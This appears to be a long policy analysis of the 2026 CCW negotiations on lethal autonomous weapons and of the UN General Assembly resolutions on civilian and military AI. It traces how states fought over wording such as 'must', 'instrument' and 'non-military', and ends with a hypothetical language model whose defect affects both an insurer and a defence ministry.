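| Legal review after significant modifications | Superfluous (Russia); unclear threshold (New Zealand) | Still in the draft of 3 September, with a new threshold |
| Ability to limit the number of engagements | Already part of "scale of operation" | Chair removed it in August |
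| Assessment of ethical considerations | Undefined, and not required by IHL (Canada) | Gone from the adopted report |
| States should take the elements into account in design and development | Unclear what states must do (United States); mixes obligations with advice (Israel) | References to design and development gone from the adopted report |

The ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects mattered most to the ICRC, whose August working paper connected it to the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Israel wanted to remove "anticipated", because Additional Protocol I refers only to effects that users cannot limit, and unexpected things often happen in war. But the draft required users to anticipate effects only to the extent that IHL demands, and a commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm without anticipating it. Singapore, which opposed Ireland's proposal on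 control, asked to keep "anticipated" in that paragraph, saying that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction. Human Rights Watch does not include the ban in its list of what the final report lost, but this is only modest evidence that the ban survived, since the list also leaves out the duty on manufacture and acquisition.

That duty had a fixable drafting problem. The December draft let states keep a minimum number of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and developing countermeasures, and required them to destroy the weapons afterwards. India pointed out that the later draft had dropped this exception. South Korea wanted an exception before it would accept the paragraph, and France and Sweden wanted to protect research on countermeasures. Türkiye and Israel wanted to delete the whole paragraph. Türkiye argued that IHL does not generally ban the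 manufacture or transfer of weapons outside special treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines.

Russia found the paragraph against manufacturing unlawful weapons illogical, because a legal review should already stop a state from producing them. Norway answered that the two provisions worked together, since the review identifies an unlawful weapon and the paragraph tells the state not to manufacture it. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair explained his decision by saying that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

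The limit on engagements, which was deleted, was one of the clearest provisions. Norway explained that a commander could cap the number of attacks a weapon makes before a person has to authorise more. This came close to Article 36's original demand for human control over individual attacks. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" covered the idea, but a government can say it has limited the scale of an operation without setting a number. Norway, the ICRC and Nigeria wanted the more concrete wording back, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

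The Chair was able to fix a problem with the wording on legal review of modified weapons. The draft required a new review if a change had a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. New Zealand objected that a state might need a review just to find out whether the impact was substantial. It suggested "material" as one alternative, and the United Kingdom said that lawyers who review weapons already know that standard. The Chair adopted the word throughout the draft. A state may still need a review to find out whether an impact is material, but reviewers will be more familiar with the test.

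The rule on mission parameters was also still in the text on the last day. Belgium had noticed that the human who authorises a change could be an employee of the manufacturer, far from the operation, and wanted the rule to specify a person operating the system. Türkiye had the opposite concern, and said in its statement of 4 September that it understood the rule to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had already authorised.

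### Unclear words and unwanted duties

Canada objected to "ethical considerations" mainly on grounds of clarity, calling it an undefined concept that blurred law and policy, but it was open to mentioning ethics in the paragraph on guidance and instructions. South Korea likewise supported the purpose of the provision on manufacture but asked for an exception and a softer verb. Both states proposed wording they could have accepted.

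Israel's response to the new phrase suggests that it cared about more than word order. It welcomed "control and human judgment", then asked the Chair to delete the human determination from the next sentence and to make the list of measures non-obligatory. It told the group that human-machine interaction, judgement and control are not standalone rules of IHL. Israel may well have been right that the old phrase was misleading, but the new one did not make it willing to accept a duty beyond existing law.

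The American position is harder to classify. The United States opposed a separate ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, but said it could work with both concepts. It also offered detailed alternatives for the measures on control, some of them firmer than the Chair's. It resisted new obligations more than specific language about existing ones. The Philippines described the same division among the states generally, between those that thought IHL was enough and those that wanted further safeguards for autonomous weapons.

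Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. The transcripts support the charge but also show objections from China, India, Israel and Türkiye. South Korea and Canada were among those that would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture. The organisation also complained that the report had narrowed its legal basis from all international law to IHL alone, which seems overstated. The Chair described the adopted standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble that Australia understood to include the law of state responsibility. Norway thought it would also cover human rights law where that law applies in war.

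Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The timing of the final cuts supports this complaint. On 3 September, Switzerland said the draft was already the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil called further dilution "untenable". The four terms on understanding the weapon disappeared after that, and both countries still let the report pass. But the objections were often older. Austria said that no delegation had previously questioned the ban on uncontrollable effects, while the United States said it had consistently called the paragraph unclear.

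The Chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and stressed that states had reached them by consensus. The elements go further than the 2022 conclusions because the GGE has now agreed that using these weapons lawfully requires control and human judgement. But the states that wanted strict rules lost a great deal compared with the November 2024 draft, above all the prohibition on using a weapon without such control. Even Austria called the common understanding "no minor feat".

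At the same preparatory meeting, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but said that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control for themselves.

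## Instrument, protocol or treaty: the legal status of the weapons text

When states adopted the GGE's report in September 2026, they agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and on the need for control and human judgement, but not on whether any of it would become law. Since 2023 they had avoided that question by calling the future text an "instrument", a word lawyers use for any formal document, from a treaty to a declaration. States that wanted new law asked for a "protocol", a treaty attached to the CCW.

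### From "discuss" to "formulate"

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that these weapons raised. Digital Watch records three such meetings between 2014 and 2016. Governments risked little by taking part, because they could discuss the questions without agreeing on anything.

The parties created the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016 and asked it to explore and agree on possible recommendations. The group now had to agree on something, but it could do so by recommending further talks. In 2019 the parties asked for recommendations on a "normative and operational framework". "Framework" suggested a set of rules, but these could be new law, existing law or military good practice.

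The group's 2021 mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022), taking into account the CCW's existing protocols. States that wanted a treaty could therefore propose a protocol, but the term "measures" was broad enough to include a training programme for officers. The group adopted its 2022 and 2023 reports under this mandate.

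In 2023 the parties told the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an ..." (quoted in United Nations, 2025). For the first time, the group had to write parts of a particular text. But it had to write only "elements", so it could finish its work without producing anything a state could sign. It could also propose "other possible measures", so its older, looser task continued.

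This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties wanted a report by the end of 2026, preferably before the end of 2025. The group needed nearly all its available time, including thirty days of formal meetings.

### Drafting without a legal form

The mandate also called for the group to work "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument. Delegates could write a rule limiting the duration of an attack, for instance, and leave for later whether it would go into a protocol or voluntary guidelines. Mexico could take part in the hope of a treaty, and Russia could do so without conceding that there should be one. The Chair later said that working on a common text had helped delegations move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

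The disagreement over legal form came up again in the choice of verbs. In treaties, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" makes a recommendation. The dispute over the paragraph on manufacture had shown that neither suited a text that might or might not become a treaty.

Using "must" was a way to avoid this problem, because the word can describe an existing duty without creating one. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) uses it this way when it reaffirms that weapons that cannot comply with IHL "must not be used". Neither a preamble nor a resolution of this kind creates legal duties.

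On 4 September 2026, before the group adopted the report, Türkiye explained how it understood the word "must". According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate named six paragraphs in which "must" reflected existing obligations, and said that each state had to comply only to the extent of its own obligations. One of these paragraphs was on legal reviews of weapons. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph did not oblige it to carry out the reviews that the protocol requires.

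Türkiye also denied that accepting these paragraphs meant accepting them as customary law. Customary law can bind states that have not joined a treaty, and lawyers look for evidence of it partly in what governments say about their duties. A report that says what armies "must" do, and that 128 countries could have blocked, might serve as such evidence. Türkiye called the text a "technical reference" and said nothing in it required states to share source code or training data. It repeated its position that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one.

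Other states can read the report differently. Panama agreed that the elements were not binding but had the opposite worry. It told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that nobody should interpret them in a way that weakened existing prohibitions, such as the one on indiscriminate attacks. Both countries wanted to keep a non-binding text from changing the law as they understood it. The word "must" allowed this, but it did not create the new obligations that some states wanted.

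### Rival mandates for 2027

The group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements, still without prejudging the nature of the instrument, and decide on future work by consensus. At the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". India wanted it to continue "deliberations" and let states compare how they were applying the agreed elements at home. Austria answered that another deliberative mandate would solve none of the outstanding issues. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days if the parties merely repeated the old mandate.

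In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. The proposal left any prohibitions or restrictions to be decided in the negotiations, which would build on the elements agreed in September (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons, offered a slower timetable as a compromise. He proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. The legal form would stay the same, since the result would still be a "draft protocol", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

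The larger European powers were divided. France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, while the United Kingdom did not join, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). In September, France had told the preparatory meeting that the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards any version that could win consensus. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that would build on the report and "command broad support", but did not say whether the group should negotiate.

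The United States asked for more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal or technical issues, and "almost certainly a multi-year mandate". Its delegate said these resources would be necessary "regardless of the words of a future mandate". It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about how they implemented international humanitarian law. The United States was willing to do extensive work on an instrument, but during the conference it favoured voluntary, non-binding norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

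### Five days and a night in Geneva

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states backed the faster one-year timetable. The table shows the changes to the mandate that he reports. He works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president confirmed the last change of verb.

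| Time | Wording | Effect on the legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" | The result would be a treaty |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" proposed as alternatives | Reopened both the verb and the noun |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols |
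| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty was the expected result, but not the only possible one |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Dropped the presumption but kept some binding content |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Left the legal form open but specified some of the content |
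| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Left both the form and the content open |

The mixed instrument proposed on Friday night had a precedent in September, when Switzerland said it wanted binding law but was open to combining legally binding and politically binding parts. For example, a protocol could prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can limit, while an accompanying declaration could recommend methods for testing the others. The Friday proposal would have guaranteed some binding rules and let states argue about which ones, but it failed, and the text no longer guaranteed any.

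The delegates also argued over what the instrument would do. Some wanted it mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a draft seen by Reuters asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Codifying a rule means writing down what states are already obliged to do, so a government could accept a treaty that only codified existing law without accepting new limits on its weapons. States that wanted new limits therefore had to win agreement on the instrument's content as well as its legal form.

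The adopted mandate gives the GGE 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reports. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). His remarks suggest that he expected the two-tier approach to continue, even though "prohibitions and restrictions" no longer appeared in the text.

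The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. The Secretary-General had wanted states to start negotiating an agreement in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

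### Whether the verb or the noun mattered more

Most reporting focused on the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". The new verb does not prevent a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The Geneva group's 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", but the group's task was to produce "possible measures", and no treaty followed.

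Losing "protocol" was probably the larger concession. A group that had to "elaborate a protocol" would have been drafting a treaty, whereas one that had to "negotiate an instrument" could still have produced guidelines. Russia's objection to "negotiate" makes more sense if it wanted to avoid any suggestion that treaty talks had begun, but by then the other states had already given up "protocol", which would have required a treaty.

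Russia and the United States resisted a protocol even though it would bind only the states that ratified it. One possible reason is that a widely accepted treaty can make a weapon politically damaging to use, even for states that have not joined, and can contribute to customary law over time. India expressed a related concern in September when it asked states to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". Russia said that autonomous weapons had big advantages under IHL, and a government with that view has reason to oppose a protocol even if it never intends to join.

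### The majorities in New York

While the GGE was drafting, the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year. States vote first in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The table gives the committee votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
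| 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to every state |
| 2025 (resolution 80/57) | 156 | – | – | Work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 (draft resolution) | 163 | 5 | 9 | "advance to negotiations on an instrument" in the CCW |

The full Assembly adopted the first resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023), and the second by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). The second resolution set up talks in New York, which mattered to campaigners because they included all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). States outside the CCW can attend its meetings as observers but have no part in the decision.

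None of these requests was for a treaty. The 2025 resolution mentions a "legally binding instrument" only in its preamble, where the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's calls to negotiate one. The operative paragraph refers to "an instrument", as does the 2026 request to advance to negotiations. The sponsors therefore used the neutral term from Geneva even though they could win a vote in the Assembly without Russia. This probably helped them keep a large majority, but it also makes the 163 votes in 2026 weaker evidence of support for binding rules, since a state could vote in favour without wanting them.

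The size of the majority changed little, but the countries opposing the text changed. A United Nations summary of the 2023 committee vote lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against the draft, with China, Israel and Türkiye among those abstaining. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in 2024, while India abstained. The United States neither opposed the text nor abstained in either vote. In October 2026, when the text asked for negotiations, the United States and Israel joined Belarus, North Korea and Russia in voting against it.

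Governments favouring a treaty could not turn this majority into a decision in Geneva, because the Assembly could only recommend that the CCW's parties negotiate, and the parties decide by consensus. The Assembly could start its own negotiations, and in 2013 it had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference. But an autonomous weapons treaty made this way would bind the United States, Russia or Israel only if they joined it. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned in September that moving the talks out of the CCW could deepen divisions between states.

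### How many states wanted binding rules

Published counts of support range from about 50 states to 163 because they measure different things. About 50 states joined the October call for a strict mandate. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Jurist reported that during the conference the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

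Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign counts 130 states worldwide in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen opposed. A state can support a treaty in principle without having said that it is ready to negotiate on a particular draft, so the counts are compatible. The campaign has an interest in a high number, but even the Reuters figure of some 100 states in support of binding rules leaves the opponents in a small minority.

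### Time for drafting or a postponed decision

Calling the text an "instrument" in 2023 gave the group useful time. It used the three years to agree on a description of the weapons, something the American delegate said had "long eluded us". A mandate for a protocol would almost certainly not have won consensus, and a mandate only to continue discussions would have given delegates less reason to settle the wording. States that wanted a treaty gave up little, because there was not yet an agreed text to turn into one.

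The case for keeping the ambiguous word "instrument" was weaker in 2026. The group still had drafting to do. France said the report lacked provisions on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limits to the changes a weapon could make to its own mission parameters. The United States also wanted more work on reviews and on how existing rules apply. But the group could have done all of this under a mandate to draft a protocol. It now needed the ambiguous word only to get the consent of states that did not want a treaty, and no longer to begin writing.

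Using the word "instrument" in 2026 therefore mainly postponed the decision on legal form. That may have been better than no mandate, because the old one was expiring and the group would have had no agreed task in 2027. The new mandate also requires the group to address legal form, which the 2023 mandate required it to leave open. But Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Meanwhile, states that want a treaty have a reason to stay in Geneva for two more years instead of negotiating one elsewhere.

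## Military and non-military AI in the UN General Assembly

The phrase "non-military domain" let states in the UN General Assembly pass resolutions on AI in general without deciding what AI is, much as the word "instrument" let states in Geneva write rules for autonomous weapons without deciding whether those rules would be binding. The phrase excludes military uses of AI, however AI is defined. The General Assembly has used it in three resolutions on civilian AI since March 2024. A separate series of resolutions covers only military AI.

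### A list of good qualities

The United States introduced the first of the civilian texts, General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). More than 120 states co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the United Nations.

The resolution does not define an AI system. It explains only the longer term "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", which covers systems "in the non-military domain" that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, responsible and oriented towards sustainable development, and that fully respect human rights and international law. The explanation also lists eleven stages in a system's life, from "pre-design" to decommissioning.

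An official could not use this list to decide whether a spreadsheet that forecasts sales is an AI system, or how well a chatbot must explain its answers to count as explainable. But little depended on those questions, because the resolution mostly calls on governments to promote safe AI, and each can do that with its own idea of AI and of safety. A law that fines companies for selling unsafe AI would need definitions precise enough for a court to apply.

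The non-military limit probably did more to make the text acceptable. In September 2026, Russia, India, Israel and China all objected to the word "explainable" in the Geneva report on autonomous weapons, and the word was removed. In 2024, none of them had asked for a vote on a resolution that applied the same word to civilian AI. Part of the reason is that the Geneva text might have become a treaty, but a government can also more easily agree that AI should be explainable when that standard doesn't apply to its weapons.

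The resolution's strongest request is in its fifth operative paragraph, which calls on all states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A campaigner could cite it against a police program that picks suspects by ethnicity. The paragraph does not define undue risks or specify who decides. Another paragraph calls on states to help developing countries with funding, infrastructure and technology, but it asks for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so companies are not required to share their technology. The longest paragraph only "encourages" states to promote its seventeen measures, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. These measures include testing before deployment, labels for AI-generated content, and human review of automated decisions.

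The resolution includes "non-military" in its explanation of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but its paragraph on ceasing use refers simply to "artificial intelligence systems". Read literally, that paragraph might also cover an army's surveillance program. That reading is weak, because the resolution as a whole is about sustainable development. The later resolutions avoid the problem by limiting the whole text to non-military AI.

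### China's resolution and UNESCO's Recommendation

China led the next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311, 2024). It aims to help developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use AI. More than 140 states sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as "more general" and thanked the United States for its positive role.

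The Chinese text also has no definition of AI. Its list of qualities is shorter, omitting "privacy preserving" and "responsible", and describes what AI systems should be like rather than defining a term. Its military exclusion is broader, since the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Most of its requests concern training, investment and shared research. The General Assembly also asks the Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties developing countries face, with recommendations.

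One paragraph of the resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of the adoption, Fu criticised a proposed US rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. China could cite the paragraph against such restrictions. The United States defends them largely by arguing that the technology would benefit China's armed forces, so it could answer that the resolution does not cover military uses. Both countries could therefore support the paragraph without changing their policies.

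UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had avoided the problem differently in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* of November 2021. Its members declined to fix a single definition because it would have to change as the technology did. The Recommendation instead describes AI systems as systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically with some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This working description, much like the Geneva group's characterisation of autonomous weapons, gives readers some idea of the subject, unlike the Assembly's list of desirable qualities.

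UNESCO's Recommendation has no clause limiting it to non-military AI. It covers ethical questions about AI that fall within UNESCO's mandate, and includes the principle that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. As worded, that principle applies to battlefields as well as hospitals, but UNESCO has no role in regulating warfare. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the member states adopted the text. The General Assembly only took note of the Recommendation in resolution 78/265.

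### How the limit reached the scientific panel

In September 2024, heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and to begin a regular Global Dialogue on governing AI. Delegates then spent much of 2025 negotiating what the panel and the Dialogue would do.

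Successive drafts tightened the non-military limit. The second revision (UN, 2025) mentioned it only in describing the Compact, which set out commitments "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". A panel member could have argued that this restricted the Compact but not the panel. In the third revision (UN, 2025), the drafters borrowed the Chinese resolution's wording and wrote that the new resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. This still left room for the panel, which chooses its topics year by year, to take up military AI later. The drafters closed that gap in the version dated 17 July (UN, 2025) by adding "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" and replacing "focuses on" with "limited to".

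The Assembly adopted that wording on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The limit is in the preamble, but it did not have to create a duty. It guides how the mandates in the operative paragraphs are interpreted, and none of those paragraphs gives either body a military task.

The panel has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a risk but not recommend a law. Because the panel covers only non-military AI, it may assess whether doctors trust an AI system's advice too readily, but not whether targeting officers do. The Dialogue brings governments and others together for up to two days a year to discuss subjects including human rights and "robust human oversight".

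In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel covers only non-military AI, the same limit the United States had written into the Assembly's first general resolution on AI two years earlier.

The next formal opportunity to change the scope of the work is the review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. At that review, states may decide whether and how the two mandates continue. The appointment could not change the scope because the Assembly was voting only on names. Nor could the first full Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, because a Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs.

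Limiting a draft to non-military AI no longer guarantees agreement. In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before that process had properly started. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural objections. None of these objections was about military AI, so excluding it could not resolve them.

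### The military resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a parallel resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (resolution 79/239). It "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain" and also leaves AI undefined. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for the draft in November 2024, and only Russia and North Korea opposed it. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December.

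The resolution promotes "responsible application" of AI, a phrase that "includes human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" AI used in compliance with international law. This list adds "accountable" to the civilian list of March 2024 and omits "explainable", "reliable" and "privacy preserving". The word "includes" leaves the list open, so governments can add other qualities. The preamble mentions safeguards "that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". Including both "judgment" and "control" allowed states on either side of the Geneva dispute over those words to vote for the resolution.

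The operative paragraphs require little of states. They affirm that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, which no state would easily deny. The resolution "encourages" states to assess the technology's implications and hold discussions, and calls on them to help developing countries "on a voluntary basis". It also asks the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The UN's work on AI therefore had three parts: civilian AI, autonomous weapons, and other military uses of AI.

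The UN Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarised governments' submissions and catalogued their proposals for new norms, without prejudice to any state's position. According to the UN transcript, South Korea then presented a second resolution with more than 60 co-sponsors and described an informal exchange in Geneva as the new element. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 as resolution 80/58, with 167 votes in favour, 5 against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and 5 abstentions.

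The United States voted for the first resolution but against the second, although the second added only three days of talks. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports the US argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN is a gross violation of national sovereignty. The wording of the resolution is very unlikely to have been the objection. The United States did not attend the exchange in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

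Most states at the exchange wanted a permanent UN process, and many suggested an open-ended working group, which every UN member can join. China supported a new process. Russia was willing to take part if decisions were made by consensus, and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which already works that way. As Just Security points out, the United States had prevented that commission from holding formal meetings in 2026, so Russia was offering a forum where either country could block anything it disliked. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* that the UN was starting a new initiative on the subject.

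### What "responsible" commits a state to

The most practical account of responsible military AI comes from outside the UN. The United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and released a revised version for other governments to endorse that November. By late 2024, 58 states, including the United States, had endorsed it.

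Unlike the Assembly's resolutions, the Declaration explains both of its main terms. AI "may be understood" as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Autonomy "may be understood" to involve a system operating without further human intervention after activation. The first description is broad enough to cover a pocket calculator. The second resembles the Pentagon's test for autonomous weapons but applies to any system, including a supply robot. Both are loose enough for a military to keep using its existing terms. The broad wording also carried little risk for states, because the Declaration is not legally binding and bans nothing.

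Its measures are fairly concrete. Endorsing states believe they should test military AI for defined uses, train the people who rely on it, have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, and build in a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

The February version also called for states to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States probably omitted this sentence from the November version to attract many endorsers, since most of them have no nuclear weapons and some might not want to endorse a sentence that presupposes their use. The United States still supported the principle, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

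A year later the Assembly adopted its own text on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia had opposed it in committee. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which covers more than the decision to fire. An early-warning network that uses AI to sort radar signals is part of those systems even if a president alone decides whether to fire. A nuclear power could therefore consistently accept a promise limited to the decision to fire and reject the Assembly's wider demand. But the United States would probably have voted the same way anyway, because it objects to UN action on AI.

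A third set of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a "Call to Action" that mostly invited further discussion. About 60 governments also supported the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine, told the Geneva exchange that the process was "destructive" and that a narrow group was imposing ready-made solutions on others.

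More demanding texts do not fully explain the fall in support. The American government changed between the second and third summits, and the United States also suspended work on its own Declaration, which had not become stricter. More demanding texts better explain China's choice to support a general appeal in 2023 and refuse a more detailed text in 2024. Kenya will host a fourth summit in April 2027.

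Calling AI "responsible" commits a state to very little unless a text attaches measures to the word. In resolution 79/239, it means roughly "safe and lawful", and states are already obliged to act lawfully. In the Declaration, it includes testing, training and a way to switch a system off, which are concrete practices that an outsider could ask about. But no body checks whether endorsers follow them, and states that did not endorse the Declaration have made no such promise.

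### One language model with two customers

Suppose a company sells access to a general-purpose language model it has trained. An insurer uses the model to assess flood damage claims. A defence ministry connects the same model to intelligence reports and uses it to suggest buildings to attack, and an officer approves or rejects each suggestion. The table shows which texts apply.

| Text | The insurer's use | The ministry's use |
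|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | Encourages notice, explanation and human review of decisions | Outside the non-military limit |
| Resolution 78/311 | Covered, mainly through help for developing countries | Outside the limit |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Covered | The principle on life-and-death decisions fits, but UNESCO's mandate does not extend to warfare |
| Resolution 79/325 | The panel may study it | The panel may not study it |
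| Resolution 79/239 | Excluded as civilian | Covered, but no particular safeguard is required |
| Geneva description of autonomous weapons | Not covered | Normally not covered, because a person approves each strike |
| Political Declaration | Not covered | Covered, if the state has endorsed it |

International humanitarian law still applies to the ministry's use, but the only Assembly resolution in the table that covers this use contains no measure specific to it. The Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law whose researchers attended the June exchange, reported growing recognition there that such decision-support systems need separate attention.

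Suppose the model often confuses two villages whose names differ by one letter. The insurer refuses to pay a farmer whose house was flooded, and the ministry's officer receives a suggested target in the wrong village. Both errors come from how the company trained and tested the model before the insurer or the ministry became a customer.

The resolutions are hardest to apply to the company's training of the model. Resolution 79/239 covers the whole life cycle of "capabilities applied in the military domain", including pre-design and design, so once the ministry uses the model, a reader could argue that the resolution also covers the company's original work. But the same sentence excludes civilian AI, and the company was building a civilian product. Resolution 78/265 also covers design and testing, but only for non-military systems. Both resolutions might therefore apply to the training, or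 neither might.

Information about the defect may not be shared either. Resolution 78/265 encourages ways for users and outsiders to report flaws in AI systems after deployment. If the insurer finds the defect, the resolution supports telling the company, which could then warn all its customers. The Assembly has not asked the ministry to tell anyone if it finds the defect first, and the ministry has a reason for secrecy, since a report might reveal how it chooses targets. If the ministry stayed silent, the farmer's insurer would go on using the faulty model.

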